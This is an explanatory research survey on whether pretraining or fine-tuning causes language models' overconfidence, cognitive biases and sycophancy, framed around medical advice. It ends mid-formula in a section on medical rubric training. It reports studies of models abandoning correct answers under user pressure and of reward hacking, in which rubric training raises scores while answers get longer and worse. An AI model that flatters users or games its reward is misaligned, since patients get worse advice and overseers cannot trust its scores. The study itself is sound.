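OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report provided early evidence in 2023, finding that the model's calibration got worse after fine-tuning. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made the same comparison for six open models. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and took confidence from the probabilities of the options:

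| Model | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Base calibration error | Tuned calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 24.5 |

Fine-tuning made every model tested more accurate but worse calibrated. Calibration error rose by an average of 15.8 points. When the researchers gave the tuned models the same plain prompt as the base models, the increase was still 13.1 points; the chat format added the rest. The size of the increase varied widely, so it probably depends on how each developer tunes its models.

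Deference does not seem to explain this overconfidence. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer as either the model's own or the user's, the tuned models were more confident in it when it was presented as their own. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how confidence was measured. A model that simply trusted users would have been more confident when the answer was presented as the user's.

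*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B that the Allen Institute for AI released after successive stages of fine-tuning. On medical exam questions, the calibration error was 14.9 points after SFT, 25.1 after direct preference optimization (DPO), and 25.2 after subsequent reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The base model of a slightly older version, Llama 3 8B, had an error of 9.5. Learning from preferences therefore raised the error more than learning from checkable answers in this case, although a different order or amount of training might change the result.

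Much of the overconfidence was reversible. Luo and colleagues rescaled the tuned model's probabilities with a single number, which makes them less extreme without changing which option ranks highest. They chose it by matching the tuned model's confidence to a base model's on questions where the two gave the same answer. This reduced the calibration error after DPO from 25.1 to 5.4 points, and GPT-4o's from 21.2 to about 7. The tuned models' probabilities were too extreme, but they still contained useful information about which answers were likely to be right.

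Changes to training can also reduce overconfidence. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that SFT made models overconfident whichever dataset the developers used. Label smoothing, which trains a model to assign a little probability to tokens other than the one in the example, reduced this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy.

Not every tuned model is badly calibrated on medical questions. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right on 93 per cent of the US medical licensing questions where it gave its answers an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55 per cent of the questions where it was similarly confident.

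Reasoning models may be harder to calibrate. Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models lost their calibration when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. A model may not be able to predict its final answer before working through the problem, so pretraining has less opportunity to match its confidence to its accuracy.

### Can a doctor use a model's stated confidence?

A doctor using a chatbot usually sees only its words, not its probabilities. Omar (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, asked 12 tuned models to answer exam questions in five specialties and state their confidence from 0 to 100 per cent. The set had 655 questions, each in three wordings, for a total of 1,965.

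On average, the models reported 76.1 per cent confidence when they were right and 74.4 per cent when they were wrong. Omar gives the difference for individual models as 0.6 to 5.4 points, but the detailed results go slightly beyond this range. Llama 3 70B was 5.9 points more confident when it was right, and Qwen2 7B was 1.9 points more confident when it was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
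|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 81.6% | 82.9% |

GPT-3.5 was clearly overconfident, while GPT-4o's stated confidence was lower than its accuracy justified. GPT-4o's confidence also barely changed between right and wrong answers, so a doctor who checked only the answers below a certain confidence level would miss many errors and check many correct answers.

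The study included no base models, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning caused the small differences. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Could the confidence come from medical text?

Textbooks and guidelines often state conclusions firmly, and a model could learn this style in pretraining. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they asked six base models to state a percentage for each option, including the wrong ones. The average calibration error was already 39 points before fine-tuning, and it rose to 61 points in the tuned models with the chat format. The base models' option probabilities were fairly well calibrated, so much of the error in their stated percentages came from how they expressed confidence.

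In Omar's results, the medical model OpenBioLLM 70B reported an average confidence of 77.9 per cent, compared with 57.3 for Llama 3 70B, the general model it was built on. OpenBioLLM was less accurate, at 59.2 per cent against 63.4, and was about as confident when wrong as when right. We would expect this pattern if training on medical text makes models express more confidence. But the two models may also differ in their fine-tuning, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of medical text.

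Models may also be more likely to accept false claims written in a clinical style. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, researchers ran more than a million prompts through nine leading models. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the models could repeat false medical claims from realistic hospital notes or social media posts. heise online's *Medical False Statements* reports that the models were especially susceptible to falsehoods in clinical text, and that medical fine-tuning did not reliably protect against this. A model could learn in pretraining that statements in hospital notes are usually true, which would make it more likely to accept a false one.

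Medical training text is a better explanation for the confidence that models state than for the probabilities they assign to answer options. Base models learn from the same textbooks and guidelines as the tuned models built on them, yet their probabilities on multiple-choice questions are much better calibrated. Fine-tuning is therefore more likely to be the cause of the extreme probabilities, while the assured tone may come partly from pretraining text. Either kind of overconfidence could contribute to models' extreme answers in script concordance tests, but none of these experiments measured that link.

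## How can we tell whether pretraining or fine-tuning is responsible?

The invented models X and Y would both have told the daughter to wait, one because its raters favoured reassurance and the other because its base model already tended towards it. To tell such cases apart, researchers can give two base models the same fine-tuning, test one model before and after each stage of training, or trace an answer back to documents in the training data. They have so far used these methods mostly to study reasoning biases and deference to users, and hardly at all to study clinical judgement. The results suggest that fine-tuning often brings out or strengthens a tendency, while the base model influences the form it takes.

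### Cross-tuning

Two finished models usually differ in both their base model and their fine-tuning data, so a difference in their answers could come from either. Cross-tuning separates the two by fine-tuning each of two base models on both of two datasets. Here are some invented scores for a bias, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
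| Base B | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.06 | |

The effect of the base model is the difference between the row averages, and the effect of the data is the difference between the column averages:

base effect = 0.46 − (−0.25) = 0.71

data effect = 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09

The choice of base model matters about eight times as much as the choice of data here. A researcher who had only base A with dataset 1 and base B with dataset 2 would see a gap of 0.80, but couldn't tell how much of it came from the base model and how much from the data.

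Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used this design to study 32 cognitive biases. One is the framing effect, in which people prefer a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent mortality rate. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and T5-11B from Google, on each of two datasets. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between users and assistants, and Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. They trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, producing 12 models.

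Each bias test compares a neutral prompt with one that should trigger the bias. In the anchoring test, for example, the neutral prompt asks a manager what share of some equipment to allocate to a project. The other prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. A model's score is positive if it then picks a higher share, and about zero if the number doesn't affect its answer.

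Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and asked which models lie close together. They used the silhouette, which they averaged over all the models:

silhouette = (distance to other group − distance to own group) / the larger of the two

A value of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means no separation. Grouping the models by base model gave 0.104, grouping them by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. Only the grouping by base model was statistically significant.

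Even the silhouette of 0.104 for the base model is low. Models with different bases were about 12 per cent further apart than models with the same base, and models fine-tuned on different data were 4 per cent further apart than models fine-tuned on the same data. When the researchers compared the models scenario by scenario instead of using one average per bias, the silhouettes were 0.066 for the base and 0.034 for the data. Both were significant, so the fine-tuning data also had a detectable effect.

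The overall pattern also hides differences between biases. The published scores include one bias that follows the base model and another, loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains), that follows the data:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan | Base effect | Data effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
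| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.24 |

Each of the six OLMo models had a stronger framing effect than any of the six T5 models. For loss aversion, each of the six models tuned on Tulu-2 scored higher than any of the six tuned on Flan. With 32 biases tested, one such split could be due to chance, but "biases come from pretraining" is clearly too broad.

### Chance and other limits

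The random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and some of the starting values, can change the result a great deal. Three runs of OLMo on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Their accuracy on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, was 45 or 46 per cent every time. A researcher who had trained only the third model would have reported the opposite bias and seen no sign of a problem in the accuracy scores. Most comparisons of medical models use a single training run of each, so some of the differences between the models may also be due to chance.

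The experiment may also understate the effect of fine-tuning. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Their T5 models tuned on Flan averaged 0.11 for the framing effect. The original Flan-T5, which had the full training, scores 0.44, higher than the original tuned OLMo's 0.35. For in-group bias, the original Flan-T5 scores 0.90, while the LoRA-tuned versions averaged 0.19. More extensive fine-tuning might therefore have narrowed or removed some of the differences between the base models.

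Six models that other teams had fully fine-tuned, three from Llama 2 and three from Mistral, gave a similar result. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by fine-tuning data. But six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect split could not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

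An effect of the base model may also reflect more than its pretraining text. T5 and OLMo differ in architecture and size too, and the study counts all these differences as part of "the base". Both datasets were for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the study did not test learning from preferences. Most of its scenarios came from business management, and none tested agreement with specialists.

### Before and after fine-tuning

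Cross-tuning compares tuned models with one another, so it cannot show whether a bias existed before fine-tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) compared base models from five families with their tuned versions. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. The seven kinds of cue included a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact, a worked example with a wrong label and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model.

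The researchers counted the pairs in which a model answered correctly without the cue and chose the cued answer with it. Llama's base model gave way in 11 pairs and its tuned version in 5,953. The raw counts exaggerate the contrast, because base models answered fewer questions correctly in the first place and so had fewer right answers to abandon. Dividing by the pairs in which the model started out right, and then either kept its answer or switched to the cued one, gives a fairer comparison:

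| Family | Base: gave way | Tuned: gave way | Base: rate | Tuned: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,953 | 0.3% | 46.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,222 | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,626 | 6.6% | 49.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | 7,146 | 7.6% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,677 | 54.4% | 23.6% |

The gap remains after the correction in four families. The exception is Qwen, whose base model gave way more than twice as often as its tuned version. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it, which may have given the base model tendencies that other models develop in fine-tuning.

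Even with the correction, the comparison is not entirely fair. The base and tuned models received identical prompts, but only the tuned models have learned a chat format, which puts markers around each turn. In October 2026, Gupta, Zhang and Jin found in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that the format greatly affects the results. Four of six base models could barely answer correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, which both kinds of model can read, base models often abandoned their correct answers.

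In chat format, fine-tuning appeared to increase the problem in four models. In plain text, that increase disappeared or reversed in three of them. Across all six models, fine-tuning significantly reduced the rate of the problem in plain text in four and raised it in OLMo 2, from 33 to 43 per cent. The OLMo 2 increase was no longer significant when the researchers scored written answers instead of probabilities. The July figures therefore show how models behave in a chat, but they are poor evidence that base models lack the tendency.

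### Looking inside the models

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. In the July study, Gupta and colleagues averaged a tuned model's hidden states over the questions on which it gave way, did the same for those on which it resisted, and subtracted:

direction = average state when it gave way − average state when it resisted

A probe then predicts whether the model will give way by measuring how far the state for a new question lies along this direction. For the tuned models, its average AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance.

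Most base models gave way to the cues too rarely in this format to supply examples, so the researchers used the tuned models' behaviour as labels. They grouped the questions by whether the tuned model had given way, gave the same prompts to the base model and tested whether its hidden states differed between the two groups. They repeated the test without the cues, because the tuned model may simply have given way on harder questions. In four families, adding the cues improved the base model's score by only 0.01 to 0.09. The effect was clearest for a user's suggested answer, where the score was 0.70 with the cue and 0.54 without it.

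Because the labels come from the tuned model, the probe tests only whether the base model's states predict where the tuned model gives way. If the base model gives way on different questions, the probe could miss even a strong tendency to do so.

Gupta and colleagues also tried steering, which changes the hidden state while the model is answering. Subtracting a multiple of the direction recovered the right answer in 7 to 20 per cent of the cases in which a tuned model had given way to the cue. A random direction recovered less than 5 per cent. The researchers chose the multiple so that at least 90 per cent of the answers that had resisted the cue stayed correct. The direction therefore affects the tuned models' answers, but most of the errors remained after steering. Steering a finished model cannot show which stage of training created the direction.

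The October study traced the behaviour to attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. In three tuned models, restoring just eight heads to the state they had without the cue reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the changed answers. Copying the base model's weights for a few such heads into a tuned model barely affected how often the cue changed its answers, so fine-tuning had apparently not put the behaviour in those weights.

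Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama's base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a misleading cue. In chat format, the model now followed misleading cues at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning can bring out deference as a side effect of training a model to act as an assistant, even if no rater has rewarded agreement. These experiments used multiple-choice questions, and the same attention heads played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers.

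### Following a model through its stages

Some developers publish a model's weights after each stage of training, which lets researchers see when a behaviour changes. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of sycophancy on successive versions of three open models. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question under pressure. Another measured agreement with the user's opinions, and the third measured behaviour such as validating the user or avoiding direct advice. All scores are percentages:

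| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
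| Validates user, avoids direct advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT establish most of the sycophancy. They emphasise that the SFT versions already scored at least 92 per cent as high as the preference-trained versions.

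That percentage understates the importance of the later stages for opinions, where a model that agreed and disagreed equally often would score 50. Tülu 3 scored 22.1 points above 50 as a base model, 34.8 above after SFT and 42.0 above after preference training, so pretraining and SFT together produced 83 per cent of the final margin. OLMo 3's agreement rose most in the final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The October study by Gupta and colleagues also found that this stage strengthened the effect of misleading cues in 12 of 13 comparisons.

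*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect of direct preference optimization (DPO) on OLMo 3. Blank and colleagues challenged the model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it had answered correctly. The share of answers it abandoned rose from 12 per cent after SFT to 32 per cent after DPO, whereas the same stage added only 3.3 percentage points in Yang and colleagues' test. The difference may be due to the amount of pressure. Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals with justifications and citations, and the SFT version already gave way 60 per cent of the time. Blank and colleagues averaged over 11 short challenges, some of them mild, so the rate after SFT was lower and had more room to rise.

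Blank and colleagues also changed the training data to test the cause. In half of OLMo 3's preference data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote all the preferred answers and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote all the rejected ones. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer. A model trained on this half alone abandoned correct answers at a rate of 35 per cent, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels reduced the rate to 0.6 per cent. Across 15 such experiments with different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76 per cent of the variation in the trained model's rate.

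Tülu 3's original preference data slightly reduced the rate of sycophancy, but when the researchers replaced its answers with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. This is strong evidence that preference training can cause sycophancy, and that the effect depends on who or what supplied the answers. It does not show that human raters are responsible, because the preferences between the Qwen answers came from a rule that favoured the larger model.

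### Influence and firmness

The number of answers a model changes depends on both how strongly a suggestion influences it and how firmly it held its original answers. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured these separately. They called the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the model's own answer to that of the suggested answer the lead, and the amount by which a suggestion reduced it the push. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

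Suppose a woman asks about her father's arm, and a base model gives "see a doctor today" a probability of 0.60 and "wait" a probability of 0.30. The log of their ratio, ln(0.60 / 0.30), gives the first answer a lead of 0.69. The fine-tuned version gives the same answers probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02, a lead of 3.86. She then adds that he probably slept on his arm, which reduces the lead by 2 in both models. The base model's lead falls to -1.31, so it now favours waiting, while the fine-tuned model's lead falls to 1.86, so it still favours seeing a doctor.

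Yao and colleagues found that base models already weighed suggestions by their source, and that a professor's view moved them more than that of a stranger who was usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons between sources, the same source had more influence on both the base model and its final version. Across 13 versions of models from five families, fine-tuning made the gap in influence between sources about two to 20 times as large.

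The results differed when the user challenged an answer the model had already given. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, but every tuned version abandoned them more often than its base did at the same level of firmness. Tuned models were even more likely to yield if the user named another answer, and several did so almost as often on their firmest answers as on their weakest. Fine-tuning therefore seems to add a tendency to back down in conversation, while sensitivity to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining. The study's main experiments used models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and only three of the base models could be tested in conversation.

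Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, complicate that division. They tested 741 versions of models from 30 lines on short moral dilemmas and found that models in most lines already backed down before fine-tuning. However, they wrote the model's first verdict themselves, and the model might never have given that answer. Yao and colleagues challenged correct answers that the model had chosen itself, and a base model could easily abandon a verdict written for it but still defend its own.

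Huang and Cai also examined which questions a model yields on, and found that the base model was a poor predictor. They predicted how much each final model would yield on each question, after allowing for answers that changed without any pressure. A model's own version after DPO explained 85 to 98 per cent of the remaining variation in its response to a stated opinion. The base model explained at most 15 per cent, and the best of the other models built from the same base explained at most 44 per cent. Two models with the same base can therefore defer equally on average but fail on different patients.

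This result also weakens the evidence from borrowed labels. If fine-tuning largely determines which questions a model yields on, a base model's hidden states would predict the tuned model's failures poorly even if the base model yielded often.

### Reconciling the results

Cross-tuning suggested that pretraining was responsible, but the July comparison of base and tuned models suggested that fine-tuning was. The two studies measured different biases. They also used methods that show different things, since cross-tuning shows which factor explains the differences among tuned models, while a comparison before and after tuning shows when a behaviour appears.

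Both answers can be right. Suppose base A in the invented table scored 0.02 before fine-tuning and base B scored −0.01. Fine-tuning on either dataset then turned two nearly neutral models into biased ones, but the base model determined the direction. Itzhak and colleagues' own data contain a similar pattern. These are their scores for the original models, where the certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes and belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable:

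| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo tuned | T5 base | T5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Most of the base scores are close to zero, and fine-tuning moved all of them further from zero. In the last row, it raised the bias by 0.53 in one model and 0.36 in the other. Cross-tuning can miss a rise like this because it doesn't compare tuned models with untuned ones. If every combination of base model and data produced a similar rise, cross-tuning would find almost no effect of either.

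The answer can also depend on the level of detail at which we compare models. Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same base have similar average biases, while Huang and Cai found that such models give in on different questions. For example, a base model could make the models built on it generally too cautious about strokes, while fine-tuning could determine which patients get the wrong advice.

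The training stages also overlap. In OLMo 3, the tendency to give in to an opposing opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps after the developers added instruction-style text late in pretraining. On this scale, 0 means the model changes its answer no more often than it does without pressure. Much of the SFT data that Yang and colleagues examined came from models that had already had preference training. A reward model can also carry a bias from its own pretraining into another model's fine-tuning. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama favour words about agency, while those built on Gemma favour words about communion, and that the base models already have the same leanings.

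### Tracing an answer to documents

Another approach starts with an answer and looks for the training documents behind it. Influence functions estimate how the answer's probability would change if one document had counted slightly more in training:

influence ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Each g is a gradient, a list of how a small change in each weight would alter the loss on that text. H describes how the training loss curves as the weights change. It is too large to calculate exactly for a model with billions of weights, so researchers approximate it. The score is positive when learning from the document makes the answer more probable.

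*TRAK* (2023) presents one method for attributing a model's behaviour to training examples and describes a way to test it on facts. Researchers fine-tune a model on a set of abstracts, identify the facts it gets right only after fine-tuning, and check whether the method finds the abstracts that state them. A judgement about urgency is harder to test this way because it may depend on thousands of documents, none of which states it.

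*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for passages that appear in a model's output. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool looks for the longest exact match starting at each word, then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. In an example about the singer Celine Dion, it found phrases about her birthplace and her 1988 Eurovision win.

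Exact matching fails when a model rewords what it learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source highly. Even a perfect match would show only that the text was in the corpus. If the chatbot told the daughter that her father could "wait and see", the tool might find that phrase on many pages about colds and sprained ankles, but it could not show why the model applied it to a possible stroke.

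Attempts to trace sycophancy to its source in the training data have also had little success. Blank and colleagues found that only 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples in OLMo 3's preference data involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 examples flagged by an attribution method had only a weak effect. The tendency appears to come from small differences spread across the whole dataset, so there may be no single document responsible for it.

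Yang and colleagues instead scored whole datasets by how strongly their text activated a direction for sycophancy inside each model. SFT and preference data had similar average scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. They take this as further evidence against preference training as the main source. However, DPO learns from the contrast between two answers, and the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three models. Swapping the labels showed that the contrast can have a large effect even when each answer looks harmless, so the number of examples doesn't reliably indicate a stage's influence.

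### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether a model agrees with specialists. Yang and colleagues' test on medical questions comes closest, but another language model graded the answers, and the test measured whether the model kept a correct answer rather than how it assessed a case.

A direct test would use cases that several doctors had judged independently. Researchers could take two base models with the same architecture, only one of them pretrained on hospital notes, and fine-tune one copy of each on clinicians' preferences and another on general annotators' preferences. They would train each combination with several seeds, save the model after every stage and include the untuned base models. They would present each case in plain text and in chat format, with and without a relative's opinion, and record the probability of each possible decision as well as the final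 answer.

The computing required need not be prohibitive. Itzhak and colleagues' runs each took five days for OLMo and ten for T5 on a machine with four graphics processors, so their 12 models needed about 90 days on one such machine. Collecting enough independent judgements from doctors might well be harder.

In the father's case, the pretraining text would be the likely cause if both models trained with hospital notes advised an assessment today and both models trained without them advised waiting, regardless of whose preferences they had learned from. If the advice instead depended on whose preferences a model had learned from, the feedback would be responsible. If all four tuned models advised waiting but neither base model did, the suspected cause would be something common to both kinds of fine-tuning. If the doctors had disagreed about the case, none of these patterns would show that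 a model was wrong.

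## What changes when experts supply the feedback?

Expert feedback can be used to test why a model gives poor answers. If the model lacks medical knowledge, changing the feedback should help only slowly, because a score carries little information about medicine. If the model has the knowledge but has learned to use it badly, good feedback should help quickly. Scores rose quickly in recent trials, but it is less clear how much of the rise reflects better judgement, because a model can also learn what raises its score.

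### Rubrics revised by doctors

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 7,034 medical questions from public preference datasets. Each question had two answers, and someone, usually an ordinary user, had already chosen between them. Three physicians then chose between the same answers. They were unanimous on 55.2 per cent of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70 per cent of the time on average. Physicians matched the original choices 60 to 64 per cent of the time. Physicians' preferences therefore differ from users', but the difference is modest compared with the disagreement among physicians.

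In the project's first stage, the team told GPT-5.1 which answer most of the physicians preferred, and it drafted a rubric for each question. One physician proposed corrections and another checked the result. In the second stage, the team condensed the recurring criteria into 119 principles, sorted by urgency, missing information, the user's expertise and the type of task. Under one principle, answers to questions that might be urgent, such as the daughter's about her father's arm, should use calm language, give steps in order, and state when and where to seek care. GPT-5.1 used the principles to write rubrics for another 16,872 questions, so the physicians didn't have to revise each one.

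Lyu and colleagues then trained two Qwen3 models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), while a third model marked the answers against the rubrics. HealthBench-Hard is the most difficult part of HealthBench:

| Model and training | HealthBench-Hard | All of HealthBench | Medical reasoning | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 13.2 |
| 4B, GPT-5.1's draft rubrics | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 50.5 |
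| 4B, rubrics revised by doctors | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 55.3 |
| 4B, rubrics from principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 51.0 |
| 4B, principles and more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 61.3 |
| 30B, before training | 15.0 | 46.8 | 54.9 | 34.9 |
| 30B, principles and more questions | 33.4 | 59.5 | 59.8 | 79.4 |

The larger model's score on the hard questions rose from 15.0 to 33.4, above the 31.6 scored by OpenAI's o3. Training usually stopped helping within 20 steps. A model could hardly learn much new medicine that quickly, so it probably already had most of the relevant knowledge.

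Another result supports this. The team turned the principles into a tool that helps a model write a rubric for each question and revise its answer. The tool raised scores on HealthBench-Hard without any training. But the principles contain some advice, such as when to send a patient to a doctor, so the models were not relying entirely on what they already knew.

The doctors' revisions added less than the headline result suggests. On the hard questions, GPT-5.1's unrevised draft rubrics produced 16.0 points of the 17.7-point gain. On all of HealthBench, they produced 6.3 of 10.4 points, so the revisions mattered more there. The drafts also depended on doctors' choices of the better answer in each pair. The comparison therefore measures the value of correcting a rubric, not of expert feedback as a whole.

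### Better judgement or a better fit to the marking?

ClinAlign's training and its main test both use lists of specific, checkable points, so a model could do well on both by learning to mention more of them. The other columns in the table give some reason to suspect this. Training on medical rubrics raised the small model's creative writing score by 37 to 48 points but its medical reasoning score by at most 7. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the training mainly improved helpfulness and safety, with little effect on problem solving.

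*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how far a rubric score can diverge from the quality of an answer. The researchers trained a 4B Qwen3 model on medical rubrics and scored its HealthBench answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage measures how well an answer meets the detailed criteria for that conversation. Appropriateness measures whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, based on separate criteria that physicians agreed on.

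| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| After ordinary rubric training | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| After training with grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Ordinary rubric training made the answers four times as long. Given only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the advice to seek care. When two other models compared answers without a rubric, one chose the untrained model's answers 66 per cent of the time and the other 94 per cent. Models did all the marking, so clinicians might have judged the answers differently.

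The researchers blame the way rubrics add up points. Suppose a rubric for the daughter's question gives 5 points for advising an assessment today and 1 point for each of ten minor items, such as keeping a note of symptoms. A reply with the urgent advice and two minor items earns 7 points. A reply that omits the urgent advice but covers nine minor items earns 9, so training makes replies like it more likely. Grouping the criteria reduces the problem, because a reply then gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. Shortening the answers by 42 per cent did not restore appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the problem.

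*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal. Judge models ranked the trained model above the starting model when they used the rubric, but below it when they did not. Training had made the answers more complete but less factually correct and less concise.

The model that marks the answers can add to the problem. When GPT-4o-mini marked medical answers during training, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the newly earned credits at first and 65 per cent by the end. With a better marker, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Often the marker gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. For example, if the criterion was "advises assessment today and explains the risk of stroke", it might give full credit to a reply that only explains the risk. *MetaRubric* (2026)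 reports that markers also give high scores when the required information is missing.

These results do not show that ClinAlign's models got worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a different collection of rubrics and trained for 300 steps with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, whereas ClinAlign's training usually levelled off within 20 steps. But Lyu and colleagues did not report appropriateness separately, and their marker agreed with HealthBench's usual grader on only 87.6 per cent of judgements, so some of the gain could come from a better fit to the marking.

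Clinicians' choices seem to depend less on style. On *MedArena* (2026), a platform where clinicians compare answers to their own questions, the ranking of 12 models stayed stable after the researchers adjusted 1,571 choices for length and formatting. But the clinicians' ratings on MOOVE showed that a high rank does not guarantee safe answers.

### Giving safety a veto

Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, tried to stop a model from making up for a dangerous statement with useful ones. Their rubrics have three parts: basic proficiency, a bonus for qualities such as empathy, and a list of safety violations. The reward for an answer is:

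reward = (proficiency + α × bonuses, capped at 1 + β) − λ × violations

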